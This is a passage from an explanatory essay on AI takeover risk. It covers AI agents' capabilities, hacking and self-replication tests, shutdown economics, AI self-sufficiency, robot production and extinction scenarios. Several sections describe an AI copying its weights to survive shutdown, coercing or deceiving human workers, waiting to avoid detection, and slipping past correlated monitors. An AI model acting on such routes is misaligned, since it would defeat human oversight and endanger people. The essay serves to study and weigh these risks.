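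| Agents running for a year | About 300 million | About 10,000 |
| Share of working-age population | About 6 percent | About 0.0002 percent |

An agent that never stops works more than four times as many hours as a full-time worker, so these 10,000 agents would work as many hours as more than 40,000 people. List prices also include a profit margin, so a developer that owned its hardware could presumably run more agents for the same money. But a workforce of 40,000 is still the size of a large company, far too small to be a rival civilisation. Running 300 million agents for a year at this price would cost almost $29 trillion, about a quarter of the world's annual output.

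The gap could close quickly. If the number of agents a developer can afford grew tenfold every year, it would reach 300 million in about four and a half years, or in more than nine if it grew threefold. Agents are also getting more done per hour. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, cost about $10 an hour in the same test but took a median of 42.6 hours, so the newer model achieved nearly three times as much in an hour. But the calculation assumes that each agent is as capable as a skilled professional at most work, which is not yet true.

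### From ability to power

Neither argument works unless AI systems can turn their abilities into influence over the world. Sienicki and Sienicki describe five dimensions that affect whether a system can do this. Capability is what the system can do, and autonomy is how far it can choose and carry out its own steps without human approval. Access is the set of channels through which it can affect anything, such as software tools, bank accounts or people who follow its advice. Persistence is how long its activity continues and whether it can build on earlier work. Strategic competence is the ability to anticipate opponents' responses and adapt to them. Not every disaster requires all five. For example, a system with little autonomy could still help a malicious person, and a single action could do great harm without any persistence.

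An AI system with no access to the outside world would have no power over people, however capable it was. In November 2026, Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. An AI that could do this alone would be extraordinarily capable, and if it could work for weeks without help, it would also have autonomy and persistence. But if it ran on a sealed computer and could only output a proof for another program to check, it couldn't act on anyone, so any strategic competence it had would be useless.

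Suppose a mathematician starts reading the system's explanations, comes to trust it, and asks it for advice about other things. The system has gained some access even though nobody has changed the model or connected it to the internet. Sienicki and Sienicki note that operators may expand a system's role over time, so its initial limits are poor evidence of its limits a year later.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction between capability and power in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that greater capability does not automatically increase it. Modern humans have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors, but can alter the planet's climate because of better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think safety efforts should aim to stop capability from turning into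 power, for instance by limiting a system's permissions, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it. They also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous.

A benchmark score is weak evidence of who would win a conflict. But an AI system's access depends partly on its capability, because a system that is good enough at hacking can obtain access that nobody granted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were supposed to be isolated. People are also granting access faster than a forecast of decades might suggest, at least inside AI companies. OpenAI's heaviest users doubled their spending on agents between September and October 2026.

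### What systems could do by late 2026

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of autonomous ability, is the time a human expert would need for tasks that an AI completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon as four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, it would grow from 12 hours to about 200 hours, or five working weeks, within a year.

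The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. The trend seems more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

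Most of these tasks have clear goals and answers that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes the results as mixed. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

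OpenAI's internal figures also suggest that real work is harder than benchmarks. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. METR had credited a model released in February with a 12-hour horizon, yet in October OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is growing, and that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. OpenAI's figures support Naam on the current level of ability, but they also show rapid progress, with the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubling in seven months.

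Current AI systems are weakest at long projects against opponents who respond, with no automatic check on whether each step has worked. This matters for the takeover argument because overpowering human society would be that kind of project.

AI systems are much stronger at hacking. In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). In April, AISI was still testing models on a small, weakly defended network.

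The simulation was easier than a real attack in important ways. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion, and a configuration error let the models start further inside than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

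An AI that wanted to survive a shutdown might try to copy itself to computers outside its developer's control. AISI's RepliBench (2025) split this ability into four parts: acquiring resources, obtaining the model's own weights (the numbers that define it), installing copies elsewhere and keeping them running. In 15 of 20 task categories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, completed more than half of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. It had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models it tested were not yet a credible threat, but those models were much weaker than the ones available in late 2026.

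An AI without a body might also have to persuade people to act for it. In a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 debated with people online. When it had some personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive in about 64 percent of the debates where the two differed in persuasiveness. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models are probably more persuasive. But people lose almost nothing by changing their opinion in a short debate. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, which an AI would have to do to recruit human accomplices.

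### Bottlenecks, rivals, warnings and shutdown

Even a superintelligence would have to test many of its ideas, and experiments take time. If a project consists half of thinking and half of waiting for experiments, an AI that thinks infinitely fast can only finish it twice as quickly. A defender of the takeover argument can reply that a cleverer researcher would need fewer experiments and could run more of them at once. Some research also has few such delays. METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress at Anthropic, although AI research happens mostly on computers, and work with materials or living things does not. A better reply is that an AI might not have to invent very much if it could gain control of things that people have already built. The objection therefore does more damage to stories about miraculous new weapons than to Karnofsky's argument,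 in which the AI systems already work throughout the economy. (They would still depend on people for repairs and supplies until robots could take over.)

Rival AI systems might keep one another in check. Companies and governments will have their own AI, and a network's owner can use the same models as an attacker to find its weaknesses first. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AI systems doesn't help if they all have different goals from humans and cooperate against people. They might not cooperate, since a system with unusual goals might distrust other AI systems as much as it distrusts people. But Karnofsky thinks cooperation is possible because developers build the systems by similar methods, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble humans.

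Similarity between AI systems could weaken human defences even if the systems don't conspire. If ten AI monitors each miss a dangerous action 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all ten will miss it once in ten billion cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they could all miss it in 10 percent of cases. Rivalry between AI systems offers real protection only if they are different enough and none is so far ahead that the others no longer matter.

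Early failures would probably give some warning. If ten failed attempts to gain control came before a successful one, and people had a one-in-two chance of noticing each, the chance of missing all ten would be less than one in a thousand. People have already had warnings in 2026, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) refers to incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But the calculation assumes that systems capable of succeeding would also make careless attempts, and a strategically competent system would have reason to wait. Karnofsky compares the situation to a revolution, in which most people stay quiet until they see that enough others will join them. Humans could also unite quickly once they recognised a common enemy, and nearly all of them would be on the same side, unlike in most civil wars. A warning is therefore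 very likely, but it is much less certain that people would give up profitable systems in response.

As a last resort, people could switch the machines off. Karnofsky concedes that this is a serious problem for the AI side, because most of the servers are in a few places that humans could attack or shut down. The AI systems would need somewhere safe to run, perhaps with help from human allies or a government that wanted their services. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a shutdown works only if people detect the danger in time, find the parts of the system that matter, and stop them without causing something worse.

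The last condition becomes harder to meet as people rely on AI more. Suppose an AI might be about to cause $1 trillion of damage, and switching it off would cost $10 billion. Switching it off is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above 1 percent. If hospitals, banks and power grids depend on the AI, and switching it off would cost $500 billion, the chance has to be above 50 percent. It might be too late by the time anyone could be that sure. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backup systems and people who still know how to do the work, because both make it cheaper to act on a weak warning.

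## Whether AI could keep itself running without people

AI systems depend entirely on people. Engineers run the power stations that supply data centres, and thousands of specialists make the chips that the centres use. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed calling AI self-sufficient once it could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human died.

An AI could have every skill this test requires and still fail it. For example, if only people had been building and repairing power stations, there might be too few robots to take over when the grid began to fail. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition because it reveals a real disagreement about how quickly industry would hand over the work. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own operations as fast as they can once AI can do the work, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks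 would delay this by more than a couple of years.

### What the machines would have to do

The most urgent task would be to keep the electricity on. Power stations and transmission lines contain many parts that can break, and replacements have to come from factories that also need power and spare parts. Chips wear out too. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, estimates that a graphics processor (the type of chip that runs most AI) lasts five to seven years. If chips lasted six years, the AI systems would have to replace a sixth of them every year to keep the same number running.

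To grow, the systems could at first run more copies on the same hardware by making their software more efficient, but these gains would run out. After that, in Cotra's outline, robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, which print tiny circuits. They would also have to build power stations and buildings to house the chips. Over longer periods, the systems would need substitutes for scarce materials, ways to cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protection against rare events such as geomagnetic storms (disturbances from the Sun that can damage power grids). Cotra thinks all this would eventually require science far beyond what people know today.

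Each of these industries buys from many others. A quartz mine needs trucks, and the trucks need tyres, roads and fuel or batteries. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee discussed how anyone could automate thousands of processes when most offer little profit to whoever automates them. Cotra's answer was general-purpose robotics. Developers trained language models on a very broad range of text, and the models learned to code, converse and answer history questions at about the same time, without a separate program for each. She expects robots to learn physical work in a similar way.

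Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised a plan for building such an industry from nothing on the Moon. Robots that could make only some of their own parts would start with machines about as advanced as those of the 1700s, then develop the technology of later centuries. The planners thought this would take only a few decades. AI systems on Earth would have the enormous advantage of inheriting mines, roads and factories. But they would have to keep a much more complicated industry going from the first day, because eighteenth-century technology could not keep their chips running.

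### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

*Six Milestones for AI Automation*, a 2026 post in Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defines three thresholds by what would happen to an industry if all its human workers stopped. Farm output would fall to zero, because tractors do not work the fields by themselves. The same has always been true of every major industry. An industry reaches adequacy when machines alone can produce anything at all, however poorly. It reaches parity when losing its AI would reduce output more than losing its people would. It reaches supremacy when it would produce more without people than with them. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner adds nothing to a strong chess program.

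Cotra applies these thresholds to AI research and to AI production, by which she means everything needed to make and run AI systems, from chip plants to power stations. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports her median dates for parity as early 2030 in research and mid-2032 in production. Her post adds rough intervals for the other research thresholds, and the remaining two entries in the table follow from the order of the thresholds.

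| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | By about 2028, possibly already reached | No later than mid-2032 |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Within about a year of parity | Mid-2032 or later |

Research comes first because it happens mostly on computers. Once AI systems did research better without people, Cotra expects they would learn new skills, including mining and electrical engineering, from far less data than today's systems need. The main remaining work would be to install AI in enough places and manufacture enough machinery for it to operate. By the time AI reached supremacy in production, she thinks people would be worse than useless at almost any physical task with a measurable result. Every country would rely on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

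Redwood Research's median dates are early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a version of production parity that also includes winning wars. In both sets of dates, the thresholds are only a few years apart, and the expected wait may be shorter. An unusually long delay at either stage pushes the later median back, so the gap between the two medians tends to overstate how long the second stage will take.

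Adequacy in production is close to self-sufficiency but does not guarantee it, because self-sufficiency requires machines to produce replacements faster than they wear out. Suppose the AI systems run on 6 million chips that each last six years, so they need a million new chips a year. If output without people fell to 100,000 a year, the industry would be adequate, since it would still be producing something, but the stock of chips would shrink towards 600,000. If fewer chips also meant fewer working robots and therefore even lower output, the stock would shrink towards zero.

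It may be hard to tell when any of this happens. Nobody would hand an industry over to machines that could only just keep it going, so the point when machines first become able to run one will probably pass unnoticed. Cotra also expects a period when robots are common, AI does most of the research and people do odd jobs throughout the system, but nobody knows how well the machines could manage without human help.

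### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

In the Asterisk debate, Cotra repeated her view that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered AI, driverless cars and delivery robots, gave it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 percent.

Lee is cautious largely because of his experience of robots. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company is now much bigger, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough in hardware, and he suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins held them back. He also expects it to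 take ten to twenty years to get from a humanoid robot with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones.

**Hands and touch.** Lee thinks current humanoids are nowhere near matching the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right amount of force. Robots can dance fairly easily but struggle to pick up a fragile object without crushing it. The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack sensors good enough to record what a skilled hand feels, so developers lack the data to train robots. Others reply that different sensors might make up for this, as lasers and radar make up for the limits of cameras in driverless cars.

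Cotra suspects that poor minds limit robots more than poor bodies do, and there is some evidence for this. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) mentions that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with only simple grippers. Lee himself conceded that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. Poor hands therefore look like a serious inconvenience, but probably not a barrier that would last for decades.

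**Durability.** A prototype robot might run for an hour or two before its battery is empty and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted this for manufacturing costs, which tend to fall predictably as output grows, but not for repairs. If a motor in the elbow wears out after a week, making more robots with the same elbow does not solve the problem. He compared this to Waymo, whose driverless cars handled about 99 percent of situations correctly ten years ago, when nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent.

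Lee expects companies to prefer specialised machines to humanoids, and to pay people to do whatever the machines can't. For example, a robot bolted to the factory floor might do nearly all the work while a person carries parts to it. This arrangement works well for a business, but it would fail Cotra's test because it still depends on people. She guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. If the number were 50 million and machines took over 99 percent of the work, 500,000 people would still be needed.

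Those people would also have to be in the right places, so one settlement of helpers would not be enough. Lee's examples are a mine in Chile, telephone poles that someone has to climb, and crawl spaces where someone has to connect cables. Cotra thought that millions of robots might need only thousands of people, who would wear cameras and earpieces so that AI could direct them. Lee thought the number would be far higher, possibly in the tens or hundreds of millions.

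His examples come from an economy that serves people, and an AI economy could do without much of that, including most farming, clothing and housing. It could also use methods that no company would. Today's supply chains are complicated partly because they minimise costs. An electron beam can draw circuits on a wafer without the most advanced lithography machines, although this is too slow for mass production. Machines with no competitors might still be able to use this method, but slow production would make it harder to replace chips before they wear out.

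**Tacit knowledge.** Lee thinks that if every worker in the semiconductor industry disappeared but all the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip plants. Much of what the workers know, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault, is not in any textbook.

Cotra replied that developers would probably have trained AI on this knowledge already, because automating the plants would be profitable, and that even if they hadn't, a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the missing details by reading and experimenting. Lee questioned the profit, since a plant without workers would save on salaries but might not make chips any faster. Cotra answered that AI companies already want more chips than they can get from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. Collier added that a shortage of trained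 workers makes it hard to open new plants in America.

Cotra seems to have the better argument about chip plants, because so many companies would gain from automating them. That argument is weaker for the thousands of obscure suppliers that make valves, chemicals and replacement parts. Even where the incentive is strong, training takes time. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Arvind Narayanan argued that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by working inside real organisations, and that this limits how fast it can spread. For example, a system would have few chances to practise handling a fault that occurs once every three years.

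**Biological and microscopic machines.** AI may have alternatives to robots made of steel and plastic. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems that direct laboratory research and develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In *Self-sufficient AI*, she suggests AI might eventually run inside something like bacteria, which can reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such machines would not need chip plants or quartz mines.

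Lee agrees that living tissue has advantages that factories can't match, but concludes that if robots need some of the body's abilities, the technology might take decades to invent. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, yet nobody knows how to build a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. Cotra and Lee differ here mainly about how fast an intelligence far above the human level could make discoveries. Slow physical experiments would seriously limit such an intelligence. But the possibility of rapid discovery also makes it hard to be confident of a very late date, because it would avoid nearly all the obstacles that make Lee pessimistic.

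Lee and Cotra agree on much of the evidence that would change their minds. Both would watch the number of humanoid robots and what they can do. Lee cares especially about costs and repairs. If robotics improves quickly but hardly anyone buys humanoids, he will conclude that people still have an essential role. Cotra would count specialised machines as progress too. She wants someone to map the whole AI production process, work out how many people it could lose without stopping, and track that number over time.

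### How many robots, and how soon

Suppose that factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year. After $n$ years they will have made a total of

$$10{,}000 \times (2^n - 1)$$

robots, which is about 10 million after ten years and 100 million after a little over thirteen. Now suppose that the robots wear out. If each one works for $L$ years and then becomes scrap, only the robots from the last $L$ years still work. With output doubling every year, that is a share of roughly $1 - 2^{-L}$ of all the robots ever made.

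| Working life | Working robots after ten years | Years until 100 million work |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 10.2 million | 13.3 |
| Five years | 9.9 million | 13.3 |
| One year | 5.1 million | 14.3 |
| One month | 0.6 million | 17.4 |
| One week | 0.1 million | 19.5 |

A short working life delays the fleet's growth very little, because most of the robots are new while output is still doubling. If robots last a year, the fleet reaches any given size only one year later than it otherwise would. Replacing worn-out robots is harder. To maintain a fleet of 100 million, factories have to make 10 million robots a year if each lasts ten years, but 100 million a year if each lasts one year. If each lasts a week, they have to make more than 5 billion a year, so the bottom row of the table is unrealistic. Once people had gone, the robots would have to make these replacements themselves. A robot population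 can survive only if each robot does enough work during its life to produce at least one replacement.

Final assembly of a replacement would take up little of a robot's working life. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 to 120,000 workers could run enough factories to make 10 million humanoids a year, or roughly 80 to 250 robots per worker a year. A robot as productive as a human worker could therefore assemble several replacements even if it lasted only a month. Making the gears, motors, chips and metals, and generating the electricity to do so, would take much more work, which is why the map that Cotra wants would be useful.

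The starting figure in the example is realistic. Denain and Rivière put production in 2025 at about 16,000 humanoids, and found it had been doubling every six months. But they consider this trend anomalous, because it began from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Manufacturers make about 570,000 robotic arms a year for useful work in factories, but at recent growth rates that number takes around eight years to double.

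Gears are the tightest constraint on making more humanoids. Each robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, gear units that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million of one important type each year, and a humanoid needs six of these, so existing suppliers could support about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of their output went to humanoids. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. New suppliers could remove this limit, since reducers are much easier to make than chips. Building a new robot factory takes six to nine months at best in China, and usually two years or more in Western countries.

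Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. If the example starts in 2025, factories would make only 320,000 robots in 2030, so doubling every year is not an extreme assumption once robots are useful. Such growth also has precedents. In the Second World War, the annual growth of American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. But that growth lasted only a few years and ended with the war, while the example requires rapid growth for thirteen years.

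These estimates assume that people run the factories, and they leave out robots building other robots, which could speed up production considerably. Based on these estimates, the number of robots seems to be a smaller obstacle than whether they can do the work and keep doing it. Ten million robots after ten years would still fall short of the tens of millions of people that AI may depend on now, unless each robot did the work of several people. A durable robot that worked day and night might manage that, but one that spent half its time charging or being repaired would not.

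### Control could come before self-sufficiency

Yudkowsky has suggested that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that in something like the present world the AI wouldn't win either, because it would soon stop working with nobody left to run the power grid or make chips.

An AI trying to survive without people would be relying on skills it had never tried, even if it believed it could learn them all. Suppose its survival depends on 100 separate processes, and it is 99 percent sure that it can perform each of them. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 100 work is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. The AI could improve its odds by practising first, but AI Impacts points out that people would notice an AI making its own chips and running its own grid much more easily than they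 would detect it lying about its goals. Companies that automate everything for profit would weaken this protection, because the AI could then practise openly with their approval. AI Impacts also warns against asking an AI to show that it can rebuild itself, even though this would be the most direct test of self-sufficiency.

One reader objected that the post never looks at these problems as an AI trying to solve them would, and so overlooks obvious partial solutions. The calculation above has the same weakness. An initial failure is not necessarily fatal if there is time to fix it, and an AI might get by on salvaged hardware while it learned. Some risk to the AI would remain, though, and a cautious AI would probably prefer to wait.

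The argument also assumes that the AI cares about the distant future. AI Impacts notes that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to fear its own end, but also less reason to seek power. The prospect of self-destruction is not a complete safeguard, since some people kill others and then themselves. It also does not protect against an AI that acts early because it expects to be shut down.

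None of this prevents an AI takeover in which people stay alive and keep working. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and hold it securely while still depending on people for important physical tasks. They could become self-sufficient later by manipulating or coercing people into building whatever they lacked, possibly in secret, or they might simply pay people to do it. An electrician who receives instructions and wages from a company's computer system may not know that the company's owners have lost control of the system.

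Although Lee has doubts about robots, he thinks AI could run a whole society by giving instructions to willing people through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace those people at a reasonable cost. He does not believe people would put up with this, and hopes they wouldn't. They would also have power for as long as the AI needed them. An AI that needed tens of millions of workers in every part of the world would have to keep most of them cooperative, and a general strike could threaten its existence. AI Impacts similarly argues that controlling everyone with the necessary skills would be much harder than winning over a selected few.

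This bargaining power shrinks as machines take over more jobs. Cotra thinks it matters a great deal whether AI needs a million people, 100,000 or 1,000. If it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of people who defect willingly or act under threat could be enough to keep it running. The rest of humanity would then lose its protection, even though AI was not yet self-sufficient.

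## Whether people would survive an AI takeover

An AI that had won control and no longer needed human workers would have lost its most practical reason to keep people alive. Killing everyone would still be difficult because people live in such a wide range of environments. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* points out that people would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time. An AI might cause extinction deliberately, as a side effect of its industry, or by neglecting to protect people from changes it had no reason to avoid.

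### Deliberate killing

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a study by RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy. It examines whether an AI could deliberately kill everyone, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician to look for a convincing counterexample. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction if it left survivors.

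They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, a great many people would be outside the blasts. The explosions would put less ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all farmland.

The team was less confident about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To kill everyone, an AI would therefore have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not show that a pathogen was likely to cause extinction, but they could not rule it out.

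Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles, but some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers as concluding that deliberately mass-producing such gases would be "a true extinction threat" and might falsify their hypothesis. They added that it was unclear what AI would contribute.

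In all three cases, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover what it is doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

The team concluded that an attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of these. The last one matters because society would collapse long before the final survivors died. But they also noted that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so an AI might not have to kill everyone itself.

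The Existential Risk Observatory replied that the study had used the wrong threshold, because an AI could take control without killing everyone. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants, because further resistance seemed pointless. Once an AI had control, it could cause human extinction by any means and at any pace, since nobody would be able to stop it. The Observatory also objected that a superintelligence need not limit itself to the three methods that RAND's researchers chose.

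RAND's study gives good reasons to think that a single sudden blow would leave survivors, but those reasons apply much less to a world in which AI is already in charge. A takeover could well give an AI control of the relevant physical systems and remove much of the need for secrecy, and the AI could then arrange to run without people. Of RAND's four requirements, only the objective would still be missing. The Observatory is right that this makes extinction much easier to achieve, but it does not follow that an AI would want it. The Rotterdam example also has a weakness, since the Dutch surrendered because they expected most people to survive under occupation. A population that expected extermination would have little reason to give up.

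### Side effects of machine industry

Vermeer emphasises that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident. But in all of them, people start out running the world's industry and would notice if it began to make the planet unlivable. After a takeover, an AI could expand industry for its own purposes, and people could not object to the pollution.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate how fast such an expansion could be in *The Industrial Explosion*. They expect it to begin after AI has automated most mental work and to proceed in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold through better individual work, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, microscopic machines, which are faster to build because they are small, take over production.

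For the second stage, they estimate that the number of robots would initially double about once a year. One basis for this figure is that American manufacturers each year produce goods worth about half the value of their buildings and machines, after subtracting the cost of materials. At that rate, factories that made only more factories could double in number in roughly two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

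The other method starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does as much work as six labourers who each earn $40,000 a year. It would pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories raises the payback time to between one and two years, and including the savings on human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. They think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. As an upper limit on the growth rate, they suggest that machines might eventually double in days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. One reader of *The industrial explosion* objected that what evolution has achieved does not limit what engineers could achieve. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*,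 Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings and the limits that natural resources might impose.

These estimates become less reliable the further they get from present conditions. The most aggressive version of the calculation gives a doubling time of less than a second, which is far too short for anything that has to mine and melt metal. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and admit that one kind of slow-improving equipment could hold back everything else.

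The starting figure of one year is more believable. Denain and Rivière found that production of four-legged robots was doubling every ten months in 2025, and that a wartime-like surge in demand might shorten this to five to eight months. For more established kinds of robots, they estimated 10 to 16 months with the same surge. But mines and power stations would have to keep up, and they usually take years to build.

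**Waste heat.** Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. The number of doublings that would make the two equal is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{120{,}000}{20}\right) = \log_2 6{,}000 \approx 12.6$$

Earth would become unlivable before then. A planet gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and radiates more as it warms. In the simplest approximation, its temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it must lose. Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin (15°C), so if machines produce $r$ times as much heat as Earth gets from the Sun, the new temperature would be about $288 \times (1+r)^{1/4}$ kelvin.

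| Doublings of energy use | Heat from energy use (terawatts) | As a share of absorbed sunlight | Average warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01°C |
| 7 | 2,560 | 2% | 1.5°C |
| 10 | 20,480 | 17% | 12°C |
| 12 | 81,920 | 68% | 40°C |
| 13 | 163,840 | 137% | 69°C |

This leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which would trap more heat. After ten doublings, some people might still be able to live near the poles. After twelve, the average temperature would be about 55°C, and probably nobody could survive outdoors anywhere.

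If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, it would take about 440 years to match the sunlight Earth absorbs. If it doubled every year, it would take less than 13 years. If the doubling time also halved after every three doublings, which is within Davidson and Hadshar's range, it would take less than six. Energy use would grow more slowly at first, because robots would be only a small part of the economy. But once robots made up most of it, the climate could go from tolerable to lethal very quickly.

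This calculation applies to energy from sources such as nuclear fusion, which release heat that would otherwise have stayed locked up. Solar power is different. Sunlight that falls on a desert mostly turns into heat anyway, and a solar panel only lets it do some work first. Solar-powered industry therefore adds heat only where its panels are darker than the ground beneath them, and it can never use more energy than the sunlight it catches. (Panels in space that beamed their power down to Earth would add heat, as fusion would.)

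But solar-powered industry would run short of land. Davidson and Hadshar imagine using 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or 10,000 terawatts, to run 100 trillion robots. Averaged over day, night and weather, each square metre of the Earth's surface receives about 180 watts of sunlight. If panels turned a fifth of this into electricity, the robots would need an area almost twice as large as all the land on Earth. Panels twice as efficient would still cover nearly all the land. Long before panels covered that much, they would compete with farms and forests for space, and people would be more likely to starve than to overheat.

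An AI might have its own reasons to stop expanding its industry before either point, since it would have to cool its chips and could move some of that industry into space. But chips can run at temperatures that would quickly kill a person, and machines do not need farmland. An AI that limited its industry only for its own benefit might therefore stop much too late for people to survive.

### Is a lethal environment inevitable?

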